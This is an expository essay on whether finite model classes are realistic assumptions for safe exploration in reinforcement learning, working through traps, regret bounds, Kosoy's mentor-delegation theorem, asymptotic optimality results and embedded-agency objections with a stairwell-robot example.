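# Is a finite model class a realistic assumption for safe exploration in large environments?

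## Traps, regret and the list of models behind a guarantee

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. An agent that knows little about its surroundings has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which ones bring reward, and some of those actions may do irreparable harm. A few theorems put a limit on such harm. Some of them assume that the agent starts with a finite list of complete descriptions of its possible surroundings, one of which is exactly right.

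Suppose a wheeled delivery robot is on its first day in an office building, and there is a stairwell somewhere on its floor. If the robot rolls into the stairwell, it falls and breaks, and nobody comes to fetch it.

The *environment* is whatever receives the robot's actions and returns observations and rewards, including the floor, the doors, the people and gravity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the latest action and the whole history before it. A *policy* gives probabilities for the next action, given the history. Because the environment's response can depend on the whole history, an environment can include a door that jams after its fortieth push.

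Much of the theory assumes a narrower kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP is always in one of a set of states, the agent sees which one, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. For the robot, a state might be a position and a battery level. If the wear on a hinge also affects what happens next and the state leaves it out, the building is not an MDP with states defined this way.

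The *horizon* is the number of steps over which performance or harm counts. Some authors set it to a fixed number T. Others multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.999 acts like a horizon of about 1,000 steps.

*Regret* is the reward the agent loses compared with a reference policy that starts from the same place. The reference is usually the best possible policy for the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent with a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask to choose an action and that need not be optimal. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the horizon T, the number of steps. A regret of 2√T comes to 200 points over 10,000 steps,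 or 0.02 points per step, and this average keeps falling as T grows, whereas a regret of T/2 averages half a point per step however large T is.

A *trap* is a state from which the lost long-term value can never be recovered. The bottom of the stairwell is one.

Finally, the robot begins with a set of *models*, called its *model class*. Each model is a complete candidate description of the environment. A Bayesian agent gives every model a *prior weight*, the probability it assigns before seeing data, and uses Bayes' rule to update these weights into a *posterior*. Suppose the robot gives equal prior weight to two models, one with the stairwell behind the right-hand door and one with it behind the left. It feels a cold draught from the right, which has probability 0.8 if the stairwell is there and 0.2 if it is not. The posterior probability that the stairwell is on the right is then 0.8.

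### Two doors

A simpler version of the example has no draught and only two doors, and the robot pushes one of them at every step. One door leads back to the start, and the other opens onto the stairs. The robot earns 1 point for each step it spends on its own floor and 0 for each step at the bottom of the stairs, where no action changes anything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example with this structure to show why regret bounds need extra assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

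The model class contains two environments. In the first, the left door is safe and the right door leads to the trap. In the second, the doors are reversed. One of the two is the true environment, but the robot observes the same things in both until it first pushes a door.

Any learner has received the same input in both environments when it makes its first push, so the probability p that it pushes the right-hand door is the same in both. The robot starts upstairs, so it scores 1 point on the first step whichever door it pushes. If the left door is safe, the best policy scores T points over T steps and a robot that goes right at once scores 1, so the learner's expected regret is at least p(T−1). If the right door is safe, a robot that goes left at once scores 1, so the expected regret is at least (1−p)(T−1). These two bounds add up to T−1, so the larger is at least (T−1)/2.

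Over 1,001 steps, every learner therefore loses at least 500 points in one of the two buildings, and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Tossing a coin for the first push gives p = 1/2, and no other choice has a better worst case. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for language-model agents that work in a persistent workspace, where an early choice can spoil everything after it.

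The robot knows which building it is in after one push, but if it guessed wrong, that knowledge is useless. More computing power would not help. A lopsided prior helps only as far as it is correct, which requires someone to already know something about the doors. A robot that gives 99 percent to "left is safe" goes left, and its regret averaged over that prior is only 1 percent of T−1. That regret still grows linearly with T, and if the right-hand door was the safe one, the robot loses everything.

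This model class does not make exploration safe, even though it is certain to contain the true model and has only two models, the fewest that leave anything to learn. A finite class can therefore contribute to a safety theorem only in combination with some other assumption.

### Three ways out

The most popular extra assumption is that every error is recoverable. In an *ergodic* MDP, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so a robot in the stairwell could always climb back up. Episodic learning has the same effect, because somebody carries the robot back to the start at the end of each episode. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, assume only that an agent which has taken k bad actions, and then finds out the truth, could catch up with one that acted well from the start, apart from a loss that grows more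 slowly than k. They prove that for any countable class of such environments, even an infinite one, a single policy reaches the best long-run average reward in every member. The two models in the two-door example are not learnable in this sense because of the trap, which a shorter list would not remove.

The definition of regret can contain a less visible version of the same assumption. One definition compares the agent with a reference policy on the states the agent actually reached. At the bottom of the stairs every action earns 0, so the robot does as well there as the reference policy would. Kim and colleagues give a case in which a learner has zero regret by this measure but a regret of T−1 against a fixed choice that would have avoided the bad state. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for low episodic regret over sufficiently general classes end up entering every trap they encounter,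 because they keep exploring at random.

None of this is available when the harm is irreversible. Assuming recoverability there removes the problem the theorem was meant to address. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Making the mistakes in a simulator first is a reasonable reply where the simulator is good, but Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery and rescue, and cases where the simulation misses important details of the physical world.

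A second body of work gives the agent safety knowledge in advance. For the robot, this would be a floor plan with the stairwell marked. Some authors assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, others that it knows one fully safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Recorded experience can also supply this knowledge. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, train a planner for simulated robots on past episodes, some of which end in a fall through ice or a similar dead end. In their worked example, the direct path over the ice takes 10 time units, but half the time the agent falls and uses up all 50 units of the episode. The direct path therefore takes 30 units on average, while a detour takes 20. The planner learns that falls are permanent because no episode in the data recovers from one,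 so some agent must already have fallen to produce that data.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learning with irreparable costs and no mentor, where the agent can abstain. Its cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But knowing that abstaining is harmless is itself safety knowledge, and the robot between its two doors has no harmless way to abstain.

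The remaining option is to let the agent ask for help. In the two-door building, one question is enough. The mentor pushes the left door, and if the mentor never walks into traps, the robot can rule out the second model. Kosoy argues that the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish already exists, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, which makes a human in the loop attractive. Kosoy proves a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help when the list of MDPs is finite, and Plaut and colleagues prove one that relies on similarity between states and needs no list of environments.

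### An agent that has to try everything

Perhaps low regret is too much to expect of an agent on its own, and a weaker guarantee would be enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a much weaker one. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the value of its policy converges to the best value still attainable from where the agent is. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent in an inescapable hell meets this definition, because the optimal policy would do no better from there.

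Cohen and colleagues prove that even this promise is dangerous when the class is broad. Their class contains every environment with computable probabilities. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that in the true environment the agent's prospects never approach the maximum of 1, which they call the No Heaven assumption. Then, for any event whatever, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is "the agent gets destroyed", the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets recognizable opportunities with a real chance of destroying itself. (For a chess program that would be no loss. For a robot that moves around in a building with stairs it is a severe one.)

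The proof relies on the model class containing contrived environments. Suppose the robot has rolled towards the stairs four times, been lucky each time, and never does it again, although it keeps passing the stairwell. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the real building until the fifth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is computable, so it is in the class. Since the robot never makes the fifth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the contrived environment, a fifth attempt would always secure the maximum reward from then on, and the robot's expected future reward stays clearly below that, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to every later attempt, and to any computable routine in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up, so the agent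 must try each such routine infinitely often. If one of these routines carries a chance of destruction of at least ε each time, the probability of surviving n separate tries is at most (1−ε)^n. At ε = 1 percent, this bound is below 1 percent after 500 tries, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

A slightly weaker conclusion holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. The theorem describes the limit and sets no time bound, so such an agent might last a long time. But it still rules out any exploration schedule that would satisfy the promise of optimality while keeping the agent intact and capable.

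The robot has to go down the stairs because the class is broad and the robot must do well in every model in it. The proof does not apply to a list of forty ordinary floor plans, because there is none in which a fifth attempt leads to paradise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make a model class more realistic by making it larger.

Another option is to drop the demand. A Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected reward may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues work out a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or, with prior weight 1/2, always gives 0. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the posterior probability that action 1 always gives 0 is 102/103, and another try is no longer worth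 the reward it gives up, though the agent might be wrong about that forever. Cohen and colleagues regard this behavior as reasonable, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

### How long the list is, and whether the truth is on it

A *finite* model class has some number N of members, like the forty floor plans. In a bound such as Kosoy's, the guarantee gets weaker as N grows.

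A *countable* class may be infinite, but its members can be listed in a numbered sequence. Ryabko and Hutter note that the computable probability distributions form such a class, and they regard countable classes as large enough from a computational point of view.

An *uncountable* class has too many models to number, even in an infinite list. A single unknown quantity can make a class uncountable. If the chance that the robot's wheels slip on the landing could be any real number between 0 and 1, each value is a separate model.

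*Realizability* is the assumption that the model class, whatever its size, contains the true environment. For the robot, this means that one of its models gives the right probabilities for everything it could ever observe, including the hinges and the cleaning staff.

It is hard to see how anyone could write down such a model for a real office building, let alone a hospital or a road network. The question is whether a finite model class is still a realistic assumption for safe exploration in environments that large, and how much of the guarantee remains if the list must be infinite or omits the true model.

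## What a finite model class contributes to the proof

When the robot chose between two doors, a list of two models did not protect it, but a mentor who answered one question did. Once there is a mentor, though, the list matters because it is why the robot eventually stops asking questions. Kosoy's theorem shows how this works. Its proof uses the number of models, N, in several places, some much more important than others.

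All N models share a finite set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a known reward between 0 and 1 for each state. Each model pairs a full table of transition probabilities with a full policy for the mentor, and models can differ in either one. Models include the mentor's policy because the agent works out which actions are safe partly from what the mentor does. Pairing each of 40 floor plans with each of 25 possible mentors therefore gives 1,000 models.

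At every step the agent either acts itself or delegates the choice to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees the mentor's action and the state that follows. In every state, the mentor must take only actions that preserve the best attainable long-run value, so it never enters a trap. It must also have a probability above ε, in every state, of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient planner.

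With ε = 0.1, the mentor may waste time almost nine times out of ten. Handing every decision to such a mentor would be safe but would not give low regret, so the agent has to end up better than its mentor. Kosoy points out that where all actions are harmless, even a mentor who picks at random can meet both conditions while losing a constant share of the reward forever.

### When the robot asks

The agent starts with a prior weight of 1/N on each model and divides time into episodes of L steps. (Nobody carries the robot back to the start between episodes. They are only planning intervals.) It then works as follows:

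1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one model at random according to the posterior, and adopts a policy that is optimal in that model.
2. Before each action, it checks the surviving models. If any of them gives the mentor probability zero of taking this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.
4. It deletes every model whose posterior has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.

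If the agent deletes the model it is currently following, then for the rest of the episode it takes only actions that every remaining model allows the mentor to take, and it delegates when there is no such action.

Suppose the robot draws floor plan 4, in which the best route goes through the left-hand door. Plan 7 still has a posterior probability of 3 percent and puts the stairwell behind that door, so if plan 7 were true, the mentor would never push the door. The robot therefore delegates to the mentor. If the mentor pushes the left-hand door, plan 7 drops to probability zero and the robot can use the door from then on. If the mentor does something else, plan 7 gains a little weight and the robot may have to delegate again.

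As long as the true model survives, the agent cannot enter a trap. Every action it takes by itself is then one that the true mentor might have taken, and the true mentor takes only safe actions. So the whole risk of a trap comes from deleting the true model. (If the true model was never on the list, this argument does not get started.)

Because observations are noisy, a wrong model may become extremely improbable without its probability ever reaching zero. If such a model could still rule out actions, the agent could keep asking about it for a very long time. Deleting improbable models lets the agent take calculated risks. The proof also needs deletion, because a question that only concerns a model with a posterior of one in a billion yields almost no information.

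### Why the questions run out

The proof tracks how much the agent learns about which model is true. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N nats for N models (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). That is 0.7 nats for two models, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so all the agent's observations together can provide at most ln N nats of information on average.

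Each delegation uses up some of this. Suppose the robot has drawn a model in which the mentor pushes the left-hand door with probability above ε, while another remaining model gives that push probability zero. Both have a posterior of at least η, because the robot has deleted every model below that threshold. Averaging over the remaining models gives a pooled forecast of the mentor's next action. If the forecast probability of a left push is close to zero, the drawn model is far from the forecast; otherwise, the other model is. The distance is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using one distribution when another is correct, and it is of order ε. The expected information from watching the mentor is the posterior-weighted average of the models' distances from the pooled forecast, so it is at least of order ηε.

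Kosoy works out the constant for this step. At ε = 0.1, with fewer than ten actions, each delegation yields at least 0.038η nats of information. The expected number of delegations, averaged over which model is true, is therefore at most ln N/(0.038η). For ten models and η = 0.001, this bound is about 61,000.

Once the agent deletes a model, its beliefs are no longer the exact posterior, which the accounting of information requires. Kosoy gets around this with an imaginary version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true model as soon as that model's probability falls below η. If no signal arrives, none of the models below η is the true one, so deleting them is ordinary Bayesian updating. In this version the agent never deletes the true model, and the accounting of information is valid.

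The real and imaginary problems differ only if the true model's posterior falls below η. If the true model is drawn from the prior, a model with posterior below η is the true one with probability below η. The agent can delete models at most N−1 times without running out, so the chance of ever deleting the true model is at most η(N−1), or roughly ηN.

A low threshold η makes the agent unlikely to delete the true model, but it also allows questions from which the agent learns very little, so the agent may ask many more.

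### The four terms of the bound

Write H for the horizon 1/(1−γ) and |A| for the number of actions. Kosoy's Theorem 1 concerns regret on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 means losing a tenth of the maximum reward. Averaged over the N models, this regret is at most a constant C times

ηN + t/L + √(L ln N / (Hη)) + (L ln N / (Hη²)) · (1/ε + |A|).

The term ηN is the chance of deleting the true model. Anything may happen after that deletion, so the proof treats it as a loss of all reward.

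The term t/L covers recoverable errors. Formally, t is the largest rate at which the best attainable value of any state changes with the discount factor, averaged over the models. In practice, it measures how many steps' worth of full reward an agent can lose through a non-fatal error, such as taking a long corridor in the wrong direction. Each episode may leave the agent in a somewhat worse place than the optimal policy would have, losing reward of order t. The horizon of H steps contains H/L episodes, so these losses total order tH/L, or t/L per step.

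The square root accounts for episodes in which the agent has drawn a wrong model and follows that model's policy. If that policy earns less than the true model's policy would, the rewards carry information about which model is true. The proof shows that an average shortfall of x per step yields at least 2ηx² nats of information. Since the total information is limited to ln N nats, the shortfalls cannot stay large for long.

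The remaining term is the price of delegating, and it is steep. In the proof, a single delegation counts as the loss of a whole episode of L steps, so ln N/(ηε) delegations cost L ln N/(ηε) steps. A further factor of 1/η comes from a comparison with an agent that happened to draw the true model for the episode. The real agent draws the true model with probability at least η, which only guarantees that the comparison agent delegates at most 1/η times as often. (The sum 1/ε + |A| replaces 1/ε so that the bound also holds when ε is larger than 1/|A|.)

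Corollary 1 picks η and L so that ηN, t/L and the delegation term are about equal. The threshold η then falls as the fourth root of the horizon rises, and L grows as that fourth root. The average regret is at most C times the fourth root of

N² ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t+1) · (1−γ).

Someone who installs the robot in one building will want a bound for that building, not for the average over a list. Regret is never negative, so if N regrets average R, none can exceed NR. Kosoy uses this to get the worst-case bound. The extra factor of N becomes N⁴ when moved inside the fourth root, so the N² there becomes N⁶.

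Both η and L depend on the horizon, so the designer must fix the horizon in advance. The guarantee does not cover an agent that runs until somebody switches it off.

### Horizons for two, ten and a hundred models

The proof does not give a value for C, but setting it to 1 still shows how the bound scales. Suppose the mentor acts optimally a tenth of the time (ε = 0.1), there are five actions, a recoverable error sets the agent back about nine steps (t = 9), and the target is a regret of 0.1. Then (1/ε + |A|)(t+1) is 150, and the worst-case bound reaches the target once the horizon is 1.5 million times N⁶ ln N, while the average-case bound reaches it at 1.5 million times N² ln N.

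| Models on the list | Horizon, worst-case bound | Horizon, average-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7×10⁷ steps | 4×10⁶ steps |
| 10 | 3×10¹² steps | 3×10⁸ steps |
| 100 | 7×10¹⁸ steps | 7×10¹⁰ steps |

For a robot that takes one step per second, the worst-case horizon is about two years for two models, about 109,000 years for ten, and about sixteen times the age of the universe for a hundred. The average-case horizon for a hundred models is about 2,200 years. With a shorter horizon, the bound still holds but no longer guarantees a regret as low as 0.1. Below a certain horizon it is vacuous, because regret cannot exceed 1.

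These numbers are properties of the bound, not measurements of the algorithm, which may do far better. They are also sensitive to the guess for C, because the required horizon grows with the fourth power of C. If C is 3, every number in the table is 81 times larger. Halving the target regret multiplies the required horizon by 16.

The horizon has to be very long so that the losses the proof assigns to delegations become a small fraction of the total. The mentor's workload is not the reason. In the worst-case calculation for ten models, η is 0.001 and the expected number of delegations is at most 61,000. Over 3×10¹² steps, that averages at most about one delegation per 50 million steps.

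Kosoy presents the theorem as a first regret bound for this setting and expects that other bounds are possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, acknowledges in *New paper* (2019) that such models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

### Finite lists without a mentor

Other theorists had used finite lists of environments before, without a mentor and without the restriction to MDPs. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) describe an agent that picks the model and policy with the highest predicted value from such a list. The agent follows the policy until an observation contradicts the model, then deletes that model and picks again from the rest. If no observation ever contradicts the model, the agent achieves the value the model predicts,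 which is at least as high as any policy could achieve in any remaining model.

In deterministic environments, the agent can fall short of the best it could still do by more than a set tolerance only during a stretch of steps shortly before a contradiction, and there are at most N−1 contradictions. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the length of this stretch. With γ = 0.999 and a tolerance of 1 percent of the maximum value, it is about 4,600 steps. For a class of 100 environments, the agent therefore exceeds the tolerance on at most 456,000 steps.

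Because of the word "still", the bound does not count the lasting harm of falling into a trap, and the definition of asymptotic optimality has the same problem. In the two-door building, the optimistic robot pushes one of the doors at once because that door is perfect in some model, and a fall counts as a single error. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that bounds of this type do not prevent disaster and that an agent could meet them by destroying itself. As a precaution, they suggest first ruling out every action that leads to disaster in some model on the list, then being optimistic about the rest. In the two-door building, this rules out both doors. Kosoy's agent rules out actions in a similar way, but it can ask the mentor when no action is left.

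In a random environment, bad luck can make a true model look wrong, so ruling out models takes a more careful test. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives one for a class of N arbitrary environments. Its algorithm looks for the policy on which two remaining models differ most in their predicted returns, follows that policy for a while, and compares the actual return with both predictions. It removes a model when the model's errors add up to more than chance would explain. Once the remaining models roughly agree on the value of every policy, the algorithm picks any one of them and follows a policy that is optimal in it.

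With high probability, this agent is near-optimal on all but at most order N/(a²(1−γ)³) steps, times squared logarithmic factors, where a is the tolerance. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every list of N environments. Their hard case has N actions, and in each model a different action is slightly better than the rest. The agent has to try each action often enough to detect whether it is the better one, and trying one teaches it little about the others.

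As a method for a robot near a stairwell, this would be dreadful. The policy whose value is most in dispute is the one that pushes a door with paradise behind it in one model and the stairs in the other, so the algorithm tries it at once. Lattimore and colleagues concede that for some lists the best way to minimize their count is to jump straight into a trap, and they regard this as a failure of the criterion. (Their own algorithm does not do this on purpose.)

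The delegating agent is built on posterior sampling. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that posterior sampling without a mentor achieves sublinear regret on any countable class, but only if errors are recoverable. Kosoy's theorem relies on a mentor instead of recoverability, and the finite model class gives an explicit limit on how much help the agent needs and how long it takes.

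### A logarithm or a power of N

The bound grows with a power of N, the number of models, even though the agent starts with only ln N nats of uncertainty. Going from a hundred models to a million triples that uncertainty, to 13.8 nats, but raises the bound by much more. Part of this growth is unavoidable.

A robot might face a corridor with a hundred doors, exactly one of which opens onto the stairs. It earns a reward for every safe door it goes through. There are a hundred models, one for each possible location of the stairs. Whenever the robot reaches a new door, in one surviving model the stairs are behind it, so the robot has to ask the mentor. If the mentor goes through, that rules out only one model. The robot may need to ask 99 questions, and accepting a 1 percent risk of falling saves it only one.

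If falling did no lasting harm, the robot would not need to ask any questions. It could push every door and be wrong only once. A logarithmic bound is available to learners that can recover from mistakes, because one mistake can eliminate a large part of the list.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study this in a setting where a learner must either predict correctly or answer "I don't know". Without noise, N−1 such answers are enough for any list of N hypotheses, by the same elimination as in the corridor. They also show that the ban on mistakes can make learning much harder. To learn which of 40 yes-or-no conditions have to hold together, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not can need on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) "I don't know" answers.

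Allowing a learner even a few mistakes greatly reduces the bound on how often it must abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, cite a bound of (k+1)N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions for a learner that has N hypotheses and may make k mistakes. For a million hypotheses, that is 2,000 abstentions with one mistake and 60 with five, compared with 999,999 with none. An agent near a trap cannot rely on this reduction, because its first mistake may be irreversible.

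Noise does not change the dependence on N much. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that a learner with N probabilistic models needs to answer "don't know" at most on the order of (N/a²) ln(N/δ) times, where a is the tolerance and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Diuk, Li and Leffler had reached the same bound earlier in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, where they also prove a matching lower bound for their version of the problem.

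The number of delegations in Kosoy's theorem fits this pattern, although the formula ln N/(ηε) looks logarithmic in N. To keep the chance of deleting the true model below p, the agent needs a threshold of η = p/N, which turns the formula into N ln N/(pε). For an arbitrary list of models, then, roughly linear growth in N is about the best anyone can expect.

Real environments, however, have structure that can greatly reduce the number of contradictions. Sunehag and Hutter show this by building environments out of "laws", partial rules that each predict some features of the next observation. If an environment always shows the same values for 20 binary features, there are 2²⁰ possible environments, and eliminating them one at a time allows over a million contradictions. But 40 laws, two for each feature, generate all of these environments, and each contradicted law removes half of those that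 remain, so there can be at most 20 contradictions. Their proof covers only the narrow case of deterministic laws that never conflict with each other, but the reduction is exponential. Structure also improves the bound for MDPs. Lattimore and colleagues note that counting models gives a bound that is exponential in the number of states, whereas the true dependence is at most quadratic, because one observed transition gives evidence about many models.

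### What the proof could do without

Unlike the questions in the corridor, much of the sixth power of N looks like an artefact of the proof. The factor N⁴ comes from bounding the worst regret by N times the average, which is correct but crude. The bound would be tight only if the agent lost nearly all its reward in one building and almost none in the others.

Sunehag and Hutter's agent for random environments deletes a model when its likelihood falls below a fraction z of the best model's likelihood. If the data come from the true model, the ratio of a rival's likelihood to the true model's starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1. By Doob's inequality, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/z is at most z. There are N−1 rivals, so the chance of ever deleting the true model is at most z(N−1), whichever model is true.

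The same inequality applies to Kosoy's rule. The likelihood ratio averaged over all N models also starts at 1, and the true model's posterior can fall below η only if this average exceeds 1/(ηN). The probability of that is at most ηN, whichever model is true. So the ηN term does not need the extra factor of N, although the other three terms do. When η and L are chosen again with this bound, the required horizon grows as N⁴ ln N instead of N⁶ ln N. For a hundred models, with the same inputs as before, it drops from 7×10¹⁸ to 7×10¹⁴ steps, which is still 22 million years at one step per second.

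The second factor of 1/η in the delegation term is another candidate for tightening. It allows for an agent that never draws the true model with probability above η, but a typical posterior should concentrate on the truth, or on models that are just as good, long before the end. The proof also counts a whole episode as lost for every question, though the real algorithm may lose less.

It is much harder to see how the proof could do without the threshold η and the associated weights. The agent has to ignore improbable models at some point, and the total chance that it ignores the true model must stay small. The true model must therefore start with a weight well above η. If there are N models with equal weights, choosing η far below 1/N ensures this for all of them. If there are infinitely many models, their weights must still add up to 1, so at most 1/η of them can start at or above η. The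 agent would delete all the others almost immediately, and the true model might be among them.

A finite list also ensures that some γ below 1 is high enough for every model on it, as Theorem 1 requires. Each MDP has its own threshold for γ, above which a planner's best actions stop changing. A finite list has a highest threshold, but the thresholds in an infinite list can get arbitrarily close to 1. An earlier version of the result, in Kosoy's (2017) *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, is also weaker for infinite lists. The paper proves that regret shrinks as the fourth root of 1−γ for a finite list, but for a countably infinite list it proves only that the agent can eventually learn every model, with no rate.

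## Being finite and containing the truth are different assumptions

Every real agent runs on a digital computer with a fixed amount of memory, so it could not store an infinite list of models. The restriction to a finite list may therefore seem minor.

### The argument from digital computers

An agent that stores each model as a pattern of n bits can represent at most 2^n models. Many learning bounds grow with ln N, where N is the number of models, and ln 2^n is about 0.69n. The ln N term is therefore at most proportional to the size of the memory, so finiteness looks like a harmless fact about computers and hardly an assumption about the world.

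A computer's memory is finite, but an agent running on it can use an infinite model class because it does not have to store its models one by one. The robot's unknown chance of slipping on the landing, for example, gives it an uncountable class, but it can work out the posterior over every possible value from two counters, one for slips and one for safe crossings.

A finite class can also be certain to contain the truth and still be useless. Suppose a robot has two actions and two possible observations, and its environment is deterministic. Over ten steps, there are 2,046 possible sequences of one to ten actions, and an environment assigns an observation to each. The class of all such environments is therefore finite, with 2^2,046 members, and must contain the true one. But whatever the robot observes in the first nine steps, exactly half of the remaining models predict each observation for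 the tenth, so it can never learn anything about the result of an action before taking it.

The part about ln N holds for prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Bayesian mixture's total prediction loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the true model's prior weight, which is ln N when N models have equal weights. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln N is about 1.1×10^10. That is large, but a total loss of 1.1×10^10 nats spread over a trillion observations is 0.011 nats per observation.

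The bounds in guarantees against irreversible harm, however, grow with N itself when the list is arbitrary. For this network, N has 4.8 billion digits. At that size, lowering the exponent in Kosoy's bound from six to four, or even to one, makes no practical difference.

Paul Christiano raised the same problem in the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen's agent imitates a mentor and asks for help when its most plausible models of the mentor predict different actions. Christiano's example works like the corridor with a hundred doors. At almost every decision, a different wrong model predicts something other than the right action, so the agent has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows as the inverse of the true model's prior weight, which Christiano guessed is below 2^−(10^14).

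Cohen accepted the example but found it "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, where most wrong models would make mistakes early and many would fail together. That may well be right, but as Christiano replied, a guarantee that depends on this claim needs a proof of the claim too.

Even a bound that grows only as ln N requires the true model to be among the N candidates. The network has a finite number of settings, 2^(16 billion), because of how it was designed, whether or not any of them describes the office building. Without realizability, the number of candidates can matter much more. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that a learner that assumes nothing about the rewards can still compete with the best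 policy in a finite class, but its regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. They call the situation "hopeless" when the class is finite but large.

### An agent inside its own environment

There is a general reason to doubt that any list of models a real agent could use contains the truth. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is part of its environment, so it can't hold an exact model of that environment, let alone a model of every way it might be. An agent larger than its environment could do both. The robot's computer is one of the objects in the building, so a complete model of the building would have to include that computer, along with the part of its memory that holds the model.

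If the robot has n bits of memory and the rest of the building takes even one more bit to describe, the whole building has at least 2^(n+1) possible states, but the memory can distinguish only 2^n of them.

This argument rules out a complete record of the building's state, but not quite a correct model, because a short program can generate a very complicated world and can even contain its own source code. Running the model is difficult, though. To predict what follows a push on the door, the robot would have to simulate a building in which a robot is simulating a building, and finish before the real door opens. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this situation by defining the environment as a universal computer and the agent as one of the computations it carries out.

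Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, plans optimally over an infinite class that includes every computable environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats its own policy as something outside the world that no event can overwrite. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world containing AIXI is not in the class. Enlarging the class does not help either. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same problem in pure prediction, where adding enough computing power to compute the best predictor also enlarges the set of possible sources, and the best predictor for the larger set requires still more power.

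Cohen has a reply to the worry about embedded agents. If the computer's walls don't break while the agent is running, then "the world outside the computer, given that the walls hold" is as good a candidate for the true model as "the world", and the first doesn't have to contain the agent. In Cohen's own setting, the agent models only the mentor, and it can be bigger than the mentor.

This seems a fair answer for a computer in a locked room, but for a robot near a stairwell, "given that the walls hold" excludes the accident the robot should avoid. Including the robot's body in the model but leaving out its deliberations, as the two-door example did, fixes this as long as the rest of the building responds only to what the robot does, not to what somebody expects it to do.

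### Two players who model each other

Suppose two robots share a two-lane corridor. Once an hour, both choose a lane at the same moment. A courier robot scores a point if the lanes differ, and an inspection robot scores a point if they match. This game is known as matching pennies. Each robot has two models of the other, "always left" and "always right", with equal prior weight.

In the first hour, the courier and the inspector both happen to go left. Each now gives probability 1 to the model in which the other always goes left. So in the second hour, the courier goes right to avoid the inspector, and the inspector stays on the left to meet the courier. The inspector has now seen the courier go left and then right, which has probability zero in both of its models, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

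Each robot reasoned correctly and chose the best lane given its beliefs, and that is why the courier's strategy was not on the inspector's list. Adding it may not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a larger list changes the inspector's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the courier's list. If the courier adds that strategy, its own behavior changes, and the inspector's list is out of date again. Ending this cycle requires a class that already contains the best strategies of players whose beliefs are based on that class.

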